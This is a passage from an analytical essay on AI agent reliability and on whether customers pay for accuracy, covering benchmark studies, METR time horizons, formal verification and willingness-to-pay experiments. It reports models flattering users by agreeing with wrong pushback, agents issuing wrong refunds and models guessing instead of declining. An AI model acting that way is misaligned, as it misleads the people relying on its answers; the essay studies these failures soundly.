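Rabanser and colleagues made the fullest attempt to measure this. They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. GAIA, the first benchmark, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where an agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings.

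Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model checked the record for rule violations.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Little improvement |
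| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent kept after tool failures, format changes or rewording | Near the maximum for failures and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its success rate, and whether it was higher for successes than for failures | The first improved, the second only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how serious the breach was | Far fewer breaches |

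Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The τ-bench result is less certain than the GAIA one because other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. That left only 26 to use, and with so few tasks a model's measured accuracy can be off by ten points through chance alone.

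### Succeeding every time

The aspect of consistency that matters most to users is whether an agent gets the same result each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over all tasks.

| Success rate on a task (*p*) | Consistency score | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
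| 0.8 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task correctly will do so five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An agent that always fails a task also gets a consistency score of 1, because its result never changes. An agent that always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two therefore scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36, even though both are 80% accurate.

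Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely, and they inflate the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true score is 0. The researchers also minimised the models' variability where the settings allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and therefore varies more from run to run. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. This variation makes agents harder to audit even when they succeed, because an auditor can't tell from a record of one good run how the next will go.

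A flat consistency score can hide progress, though. Suppose an old model always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its successor always solves 70, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, and people can depend on the new model for 70 tasks instead of 40, but both models score 0.8 for consistency. Someone who had learned to avoid the tasks each model never solves would still see ten failures with either one. The small gains in reliability therefore mean that the remaining failures are about as hard to anticipate as before, even if there are fewer failures overall.

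### Knowing the average but not the case

A user could tolerate erratic results if the agent warned of them. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 30% that went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, or how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. Their overall measure of predictability, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination, and is calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79, while one with the same success rate that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97.

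Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident. But every model was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

On τ-bench, models' confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but from a very low level. For most models, discarding the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat useful, but it had not improved over time and had worsened in some of the latest models. This matters for selective review, which saves work only if the AI is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

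The fall in broken rules is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to handle money or personal data, but the most common remaining breach was a wrong charge or refund. Some subtle breaches may also have been missed, because the judge was GPT-4o, a much weaker model than the newest ones it assessed. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained their models specifically for calibration and safety, though they can't confirm it. If they are right, companies can improve reliability by training for it, but can't assume it will come with greater capability.

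### When capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only when a model is always right, since such a model is also consistent and can safely report total confidence. They are responding to the view that measuring reliability separately is pointless because a capable enough model will be reliable too. Today's models are far from always right on realistic tasks, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The researchers expect models to keep falling short because benchmark designers keep producing harder tests.

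The first part of this reply is sound, but the last part is weaker. Harder benchmarks will keep scores below 100%, but the hospital's scans don't get harder every time a model improves. On a fixed task, accuracy can approach 100%, which leaves less room for inconsistency. An agent that is 80% accurate can have a consistency score as low as 0.36, while one that is 99% accurate can't score below 0.96. Separate measures of reliability therefore matter most when a model is well short of the target, or when the target is as strict as aviation's.

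### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more as an agent's task gets longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step task, which an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 0.6%.

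Liang uses this to explain why people still have to check AI's work. If each step is 99% reliable, someone must check every 22 steps to have an 80% chance that the work since the last check is free of errors. At 99.9%, a check every 223 steps is enough. Liang also cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", the observation that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much engineering effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. If Karpathy is right, each equal amount of effort lets the agent work for about ten times as many steps between checks.

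The main objection to this arithmetic is that agents notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that mistypes a command, for example, can see the error message and try again. If the agent in Liang's example caught and fixed 80% of its errors, the effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% a step, and it would finish 82% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the non-profit tester METR, supports this objection. It attributes the growing length of tasks that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

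Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, argues the opposite, that *pⁿ* is too optimistic because one error often leads to others. This is a good reason to expect failed runs to go badly wrong, but it doesn't make failed runs more common. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors. About 37 runs will be error-free if the errors fall at random, compared with 99 if they all fall in one run.

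Agents can't repair every error. Some actions can't be undone, and an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. That requires the ability to tell correct results from incorrect ones, which improved little on GAIA. Albayaydh and colleagues review studies, mostly of older models, in which agents lost sight of the goal and repeated failed actions. In one study, success rates fell from 40% to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. In another, letting agents make several attempts didn't reliably help, because they couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

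### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR's measurements are the best evidence that reliability rises with capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. These "time horizons" use human working time to measure difficulty, and the AI usually works several times faster.

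| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for Opus 4.6 are first estimates, made before a correction to the method. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, later put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, because its tests had too few tasks of that length.

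Even with that much uncertainty, progress on fixed tasks is clear. GPT-4 usually failed half-hour programming tasks, while Opus 4.6 completes most of them. The estimated pace of improvement seems more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

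METR's results also fit the view that a model can be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50% is therefore an average across tasks with very different success rates. Task length doesn't explain all its failures. If errors built up at a constant rate as tasks got longer, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but its actual 80% horizon was 25 minutes. It failed more often on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, probably because some short tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than length.

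A success rate of 50%, or even 80%, is far too low for most high-stakes work. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% success, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble them.

If that is right, high reliability will come late but on a predictable schedule. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, roughly eight doublings short of its 50% horizon. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, models' 99% horizon would reach GPT-5's 50% horizon nearly five years after GPT-5's release. At the recent pace of one doubling about every four months, it would take less than three years.

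There are two reasons to distrust this schedule. First, the 50% and 80% horizons may be drifting apart. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon, while the first estimates for Opus 4.6 put the ratio at almost 14. The intervals are wide, so this may be noise, but if the trend continues, 99% reliability will lag further behind. Second, the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small gain in reliability could also move a model's 80% horizon a long way between 2 and 30 minutes, so the growth of that horizon overstates the gain.

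The original tests can no longer measure the full abilities of newer models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to tasks whose results can be verified.

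In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's test of real office work, Hong also found that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee.

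Models improve fastest on work that a machine can check, probably because of how companies train them. Companies can reward a model automatically when its program runs or its answer to a sum is right, but they have no automatic way to reward a good research plan. Users depend least on the model's own reliability for checkable work, because a machine can check it.

### Guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can decline or guess, and leading models differ enormously in which they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

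guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, gives the other three rates. A rate of 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59% of the time. As an illustration, suppose that each model knew the answer to 600 of 1,000 questions.

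| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 236 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 200 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 44 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 3% |

In practice the models differ in knowledge and ran at different effort settings, but a difference in knowledge could hardly make up for a gap this large. To give as few wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon does in this example, GPT-6.2 Astra would need the knowledge to answer about 973 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

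All four are among the most capable models available, so capability doesn't determine how much a model guesses. The low rates also show that frequent guessing is avoidable. A developer can apparently produce a leading model that mostly declines to answer when it lacks the answer. Some users, such as someone looking for ideas, may still prefer a guess, but a pharmacist would rather be told that the model has no reliable answer.

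A low rate is not enough on its own either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate can also stay constant while a model improves. If GPT-6.2 Astra's successor knew 900 of the answers and still guessed at 59% of the rest, it would give 59 wrong answers instead of 236. Users would encounter errors a quarter as often, but they would get no more warning of each one than before.

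### When a machine can check the work

Reliability matters much less when a machine can check the output. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. A proof checker will discard the failed attempts, so the user sees only correct proofs.

The result is then only as reliable as the checker. If the checker passed 1% of the bad attempts, 16% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. If it passed one in a million, only about one accepted proof in 50,000 would be wrong. Ordinary software tests are often closer to the 1% rate because they try only some of the possible inputs, while proof checkers such as Lean are closer to one in a million because they examine every step.

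Checking a proof in Lean also prevents small error rates from compounding over many steps. If each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, we would expect about 17 errors, and one could be enough to invalidate the proof. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so the AI has to keep working until every step is valid.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied the same method to software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take so much work that people wrote them only for a few critical systems. Verifying one operating system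 kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

A proof guarantees only the property that someone chose to state. For a library used with RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it doesn't show that the library does what its users want. People still have to decide what to prove and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Liang similarly argues that, in work with AI generally, being able to check an answer doesn't mean knowing what to ask for.

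Only parts of most high-stakes decisions can be checked this way. Wrong refunds were among the most common breaches on τ-bench, and a few lines of ordinary code could block any refund larger than the fare. A pharmacy system could likewise reject a dose above the safe maximum, although it couldn't check whether the patient needed the drug. No program can prove that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, so for readings like that the hospital still depends on how reliable the model is.

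### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from giving successive models the same tasks, chosen from work where errors could do serious harm, and running each task many times. Five runs aren't enough, since a model that fails one time in 20 will still pass all five 77% of the time. It would take 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than one time in 20.

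The share of tasks that a model gets right on every run is the main number to watch. If that share rises towards 100% over several generations of models, scepticism about those tasks will be out of date, even if the same models are still erratic on harder ones. If average accuracy rises while the share stalls, people will still have to check each result from better models. If the 99% time horizon doubled as fast as the 50% one, that would be as good evidence as a rising share that reliability follows capability.

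Where models can't reach that level, their reliability depends on whether they become able to detect their own errors. On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, their confidence would have to become steadily better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which it had not done by mid-2026. Guessing rates would also have to fall across the industry without models declining questions they could have answered. Google's results suggest that this is possible, but they cover only one developer's models in one month, which is too little to show a trend.

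## Whether people pay more for AI they think is accurate

Developers can apparently train a model to guess less often, and they have more reason to do so if customers will pay for the improvement. In the most direct experiment on this question, people paid slightly more for an AI they had seen make fewer mistakes. Most other evidence comes from hypothetical choices, or from sales figures that don't separate the effect of accuracy from that of everything else a customer might want.

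### Bidding for a tool that sometimes fails

Anthis and colleagues had 577 US adults watch an AI tool draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. In the first phase, each participant saw ten attempts to turn written instructions into a flow chart of three to seven boxes. The tool failed on one, three or five of these attempts. The researchers randomly assigned the number of failures and whether they fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. To encourage attention, participants earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

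In the second phase, participants bid to use the tool on each of several new diagrams, and the software picked a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price with money the researchers had provided, wrote their own instructions for the tool, and received 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If the bid was lower, they kept their money and did not use the tool.

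The method rewards honest bids because a bid decides whether someone buys but not the price they pay. Suppose a turn with the tool is worth 30 cents to someone. If they bid 20 cents and the price is 25, they miss a turn worth 5 cents more than it costs. If they bid 40 cents and the price is 35, they pay 5 cents too much. A bid of 30 cents avoids both mistakes. *PRISM-X* (2026) applied the same rule to weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, and its instructions told participants it was in their interest to state the most they would really pay.

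A bidder who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration would bid 45 cents (90% of 50 cents) after seeing one failure in ten. This is a rough benchmark that Anthis and colleagues did not calculate.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Benchmark bid | Success rate that would justify the mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 54% |
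| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 42% |

Mean bids fell by 6 cents from the top row to the bottom, and the drop from each row to the next was statistically significant. Accuracy therefore affected what people would pay, but by less than a third of the 20 cents the benchmark predicts.

The benchmark is rough mainly because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions. Doubts about their writing could explain why they bid so little, but not why their bids changed so little with the tool's accuracy. If they expected 40% of their instructions to fail regardless of the tool, the benchmark bids would be 27, 21 and 15 cents. The first figure matches the first group's bid, but the drop from 27 to 15 cents is still twice the drop in the real bids.

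Ten attempts are also a small sample, so a sensible person wouldn't assume that the observed success rate was exactly right. Even so, someone who began by considering every success rate equally likely would bid about 17 cents less after five failures than after one. For the difference to be only 6 cents, they would have to give their earlier opinion of AI as much weight as 23 further attempts. Another possible explanation is that people who aren't sure what to bid choose something near the middle. The researchers capped bids just below 50 cents, and all three averages are within 4 cents of the middle of that range.

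Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such failures make a tool seem less predictable. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of how useful AI would be more than failures on hard ones did. They also lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool had failed five times, but this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs repeating.

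### Being told how accurate an AI is

Buyers often have to rely on a stated accuracy figure because they can't watch the AI work first. An experiment on AI advice suggests that such figures may have little effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each was to be over 21. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Honest answers gave them the best chance of a $6 bonus.

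Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the AI's advice and 66.2% after it, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. They would have gained 14.5 points by copying the AI every time, since it was right 76.3% of the time. The AI was more accurate than 91% of participants were in their final answers.

The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time and did better than most people. Afterwards, this group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% in the group that wasn't told. The two groups revised their answers in much the same way and ended up about equally accurate.

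Participants revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of, but often not enough to change their answer. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised it to 32% on average when the AI disagreed.

This is the opposite of the automation bias that some studies found among doctors reviewing AI output. The task may explain part of the difference, since most people think they can judge a face. Kovach and colleagues did not ask anyone to pay for the advice, but a vendor can hardly charge for 76% accuracy if advertising that figure doesn't change how buyers act.

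### Higher standards at work

People say they want more accuracy when more depends on it. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 online survey of English-speaking adults in four countries. Of the 170 people included in the analysis of both questions, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important in AI tools they used for work, compared with 8.8% for tools in their private lives. The shares calling it very or extremely important were 67% for work and 33% for private life.

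The gap is too large to be chance, but the survey is weak evidence of what people would pay. The questionnaire did not define accuracy, and people can call something important without being willing to pay for it. Besanson and Todeschini acknowledge that they did not measure willingness to pay. The sample also has an unexplained gap. Of the 300 people surveyed, 14.0% skipped the question about work and 14.3% skipped the one about private life, so at least 215 should have answered both.

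About 34% of the same people expected a significant impact if AI apps vanished from their private lives, compared with 15% for AI tools at work, even though they demanded less of AI in private life. The question about private life mentioned navigation, so many may have been thinking of maps rather than chatbots.

### Why uneven ability makes stakes matter more

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a theory of why a buyer might refuse an AI that does well on average. It compares the AI to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks the AI knows how to do. Between pylons, the AI estimates an answer from the known tasks on either side, and longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A person who considers anything over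 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the published average looks fine.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap between points is 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it averages 2/λ. The expected error users encounter is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) implied by the average gap.

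The value of using the AI on a task is

value = 1 − (expected error ÷ *q*)

where *q* is the amount of error at which the AI stops being worth using. It is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check. Someone who can't tell which tasks the AI does well should use it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). If the stakes rise so that *q* halves, the AI needs twice as many known points before this person will touch it.

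Gans contrasts this user with one who knows how reliable the AI is on each task and uses it only where it is good enough. His formulas give the following values, on a scale where an AI that is always right is worth 1.

| Known points, compared with the number at which a user who can't tell tasks apart would adopt the AI | Value to a user who can't tell which tasks are reliable | Value to a user who can |
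|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 0 | 0.18 |
| The same number | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice as many | 0.50 | 0.55 |

So a company could double its model's coverage, from the first row to the second, and earn nothing extra from customers who can't tell where it works. Accurate warnings about weak spots would give those customers a reason to pay straight away. Once the model is good enough to use everywhere, the warnings add little. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) similarly assumes that each buyer has a minimum quality below which they will pay nothing.

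Greater coverage also doesn't make the gaps more even. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Failures become less serious overall but remain about as uneven.

The doubling of error depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. In practice, many people ask common questions, which AI companies probably have the most data on, so those people may encounter fewer errors than the model predicts. A doctor with an unusual case is closer to the user Gans describes.

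### What paying customers say they pay for

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, surveyed 1,003 people by telephone in early 2026. According to Bitkom's *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026), 13% of AI users paid for at least one AI application, up from 8% a year earlier. Another 29% could imagine paying, and the share who ruled it out fell from 62% to 49%. Those who paid spent an average of €20 a month, €4 more than the year before.

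Some of the rise comes from a change in who counts as a user. Bitkom changed its question about use, and the share of people it counted as users fell from 68% to 58%, according to its full report, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Among everyone surveyed, the share who pay rose from about 5.4% to 7.8%. That is still an increase of more than 40%, though 41% in the 2026 survey worried that AI gives wrong results.

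Among paying users, 67% said they pay for access to more capable models, 55% for better results and 51% for greater technical stability. These percentages are based on only 78 people, so each could be off by about 11 points. "Better results" might mean fewer errors, livelier prose or sharper pictures. Bitkom's members sell digital products, so its claim that customers pay mainly for performance needs support from other sources.

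Distrust may keep people from using AI at any price, and figures on what users pay would not capture this effect. Among the 394 people in the survey who did not use AI, 44% said they lacked trust in it, while only 5% said it was too expensive.

Companies are much more likely than individuals to pay for AI. In Bitkom's *Unternehmen, die KI einsetzen, sind zumeist bereit dafür zu zahlen* (2025), 69% of German companies that used AI paid for at least some of it, while 8% of individual users did at the time. This would fit with people holding AI to a higher standard at work. But companies have other reasons to pay, such as data protection and the number of staff who need accounts, so the gap does not measure how much they value accuracy.

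### What businesses choose

Records of what businesses buy are better evidence than surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies purchases on Microsoft's cloud service Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Companies sell this access by the token, a short piece of text.

Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90% less than proprietary models with similar benchmark scores, yet they consistently made up less than 30% of the tokens used on OpenRouter. Buyers evidently paid for something the benchmarks did not measure. It could have been reliability, but speed, security, habit or a trusted brand would produce the same pattern.

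An earlier analysis, Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), reports that developers on the OpenRouter marketplace used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or that programming tools worked more smoothly with it. Gemini had also been on the marketplace for only a few weeks, and its first version had usage limits.

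Businesses chose models close to the best available for programming, but mostly chose much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the best models' advantage does not justify their price. Programmers can also run a model's code, which helps them notice when a model is better. This may explain the choice of stronger models for programming as much as the harm bugs can cause.

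OpenRouter's own report, *State of AI* (2026), goes further, saying that companies with "mission-critical tasks" will pay high prices while hobbyists look for bargains. OpenRouter earns a fee on what its customers spend, and it infers their motives from which models they use. Its claim is plausible, but a customer may instead use an expensive model because the bill is small next to a programmer's salary.

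### Putting a price on medical accuracy

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between hypothetical medical AI services that differed in several ways at once. Researchers can work out from these choices how much of one feature people would give up for another. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses the studies covered.

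People would pay only $0.08 to $0.26 more for each additional percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. At that rate, if a hospital raised its AI's accuracy from 90% to 99%, each of its 10,000 patients would pay $0.72 to $2.34 more. Together they would pay $7,200 to $23,400 to prevent 900 errors, or $8 to $26 per error.

Few people would say avoiding a wrong diagnosis is worth only $26 to them. The studies covered everyday health services as well as serious disease, so many respondents probably had a minor complaint in mind. Such estimates also depend on the prices researchers offer, and people are bad at imagining the difference between a 3% and a 4% risk.

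In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 957 women at a hospital in the Chinese province of Hebei to choose between imaginary chatbots costing from nothing to 20 yuan ($2.82) a month. The women would pay 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month more for a chatbot that was always right than for one that was right 60% of the time. They would pay 11.5 yuan more for very practical information than for very impractical information, and 9.6 yuan more for text that was very easy to understand than for text that was difficult. Because no chatbot cost more than 20 yuan, the survey could not show whether some women would pay far more than that for accuracy. It also ended in February 2023, when few of the women could have had much experience of such chatbots.

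In an Australian study of radiotherapy, people would pay $79 more for an AI that assisted clinicians than for one that acted autonomously. This was one of the larger sums in the review, though it was for control rather than accuracy. People may have expected clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes, so they could have been paying partly for accuracy.

None of the 27 studies checked whether people's choices matched what they would do with real money. Few comparable experiments, if any, seem to cover legal or financial AI.

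### Small sums and large losses

The diagram experiment used real money, but participants had very little to lose. A failed diagram cost them whatever they had paid for the turn, which was always less than 50 cents. Suppose that each failure had also cost them $5. The expected value of a turn would then be

0.50*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of success. At 90%, a turn would be worth minus 5 cents, and a sensible person would bid nothing. At 99%, it would be worth about 44 cents. Without the $5 penalty, the same improvement raises the value only from 45 cents to 49.5 cents.

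A person could reasonably be almost indifferent to accuracy in the experiment but insist on it when choosing a surgeon's software. Small differences in bids for flow charts are weak evidence of what people would pay to avoid a serious error, though they suggest that buyers may underreact to evidence of accuracy. An experiment with larger penalties could show whether people react more strongly when a mistake would hurt them.

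### Accuracy that buyers cannot see

Buyers can't pay extra for accuracy they can't recognise. A customer who checks 100 answers each from a 90% accurate system and a 99% accurate one will probably see the difference, but very reliable systems are much harder to tell apart. A 99.99% accurate system makes a tenth as many errors as a 99.9% accurate one, yet hardly any customer could know this from experience. Over 100 uses, 99% of customers would see no errors from the first system, and 90% would see none from the second.

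Users who can't tell how accurate an AI is may reward other qualities, such as agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one OpenAI model with standing instructions to put accuracy above agreement with the user, with instructions to put agreement first, and with no special instructions. When a simulated user pushed back with wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the agreement-first version 8.7%.

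Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the version built for accuracy as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. These ratings don't measure what people would pay, and users couldn't have checked the AI against a correct answer on questions such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, because there isn't one. But a company that trained its models to please users like these would be training them to be less accurate.

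Vendors could publish their error rates, but buyers would have to decide whether to believe them. Suppose each wrong reading costs a hospital $500 in repeat work. A system that makes 100 errors a year instead of 1,000 would save it $450,000. If the hospital thinks only half of the vendors who promise this are telling the truth, it will pay at most $225,000 extra. An honest vendor whose system costs $300,000 more to run can't sell at that price and may leave the market. The remaining promises are then even less credible, a process economists call adverse selection.

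A trial of a few hundred scans with known answers would solve the problem in this case, because it could distinguish 90% accuracy from 99% and would cost far less than $450,000. It would not help a hospital choose between two systems that each err less than once in 1,000 scans.

### Harm that falls on others

Even a well-informed buyer may pay too little for reliability if other people bear most of the harm. If each wrong reading cost the hospital $500 and did the patient harm equivalent to $10,000, the better system would save the hospital $450,000 a year and prevent $9 million of harm to patients. If the system cost an extra $1 million a year, a hospital that counted only its own costs would refuse to buy it, even though the total benefit would far exceed the extra cost.

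A market is therefore most likely to reward reliability when buyers notice errors quickly, bear the losses themselves and can easily switch to another product. Programming comes closest to meeting these conditions, and it is where businesses buy models that are nearly the best available. An investment firm that trades with its own money also has good reason to pay for accuracy, although luck can hide a bad system for years.

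Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom is harmed by a wrong answer but may never discover that it was wrong, so they have little basis for paying more for a better one. Employers have even less reason to pay for accuracy in hiring software. They choose and pay for it, but rejected applicants lose the job, and the employer rarely learns that someone it turned away would have been good. The employer also ends up with worse staff, but it can't trace that to the software. Employers will have much more reason to pay for fewer wrongful rejections if the law or the price of insurance makes those errors expensive.

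## Whether liability, insurance and regulation limit deployment

A hospital that pays for little of the harm from misread scans has a reason to adopt AI too early, as well as to skimp on accuracy. Suppose switching to an AI would save it $500,000 a year, but the AI would misread 1,000 scans a year where its radiologists would misread 800. If each error does a patient $10,000 of harm, the 200 extra errors do $2 million of harm. The hospital would keep its radiologists if it had to pay for more than a quarter of that. If it paid for only one error in 50, the extra errors would cost it $40,000 in claims, and it would buy the AI.

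In a study of New York hospitals, Localio and colleagues (1991) estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim.

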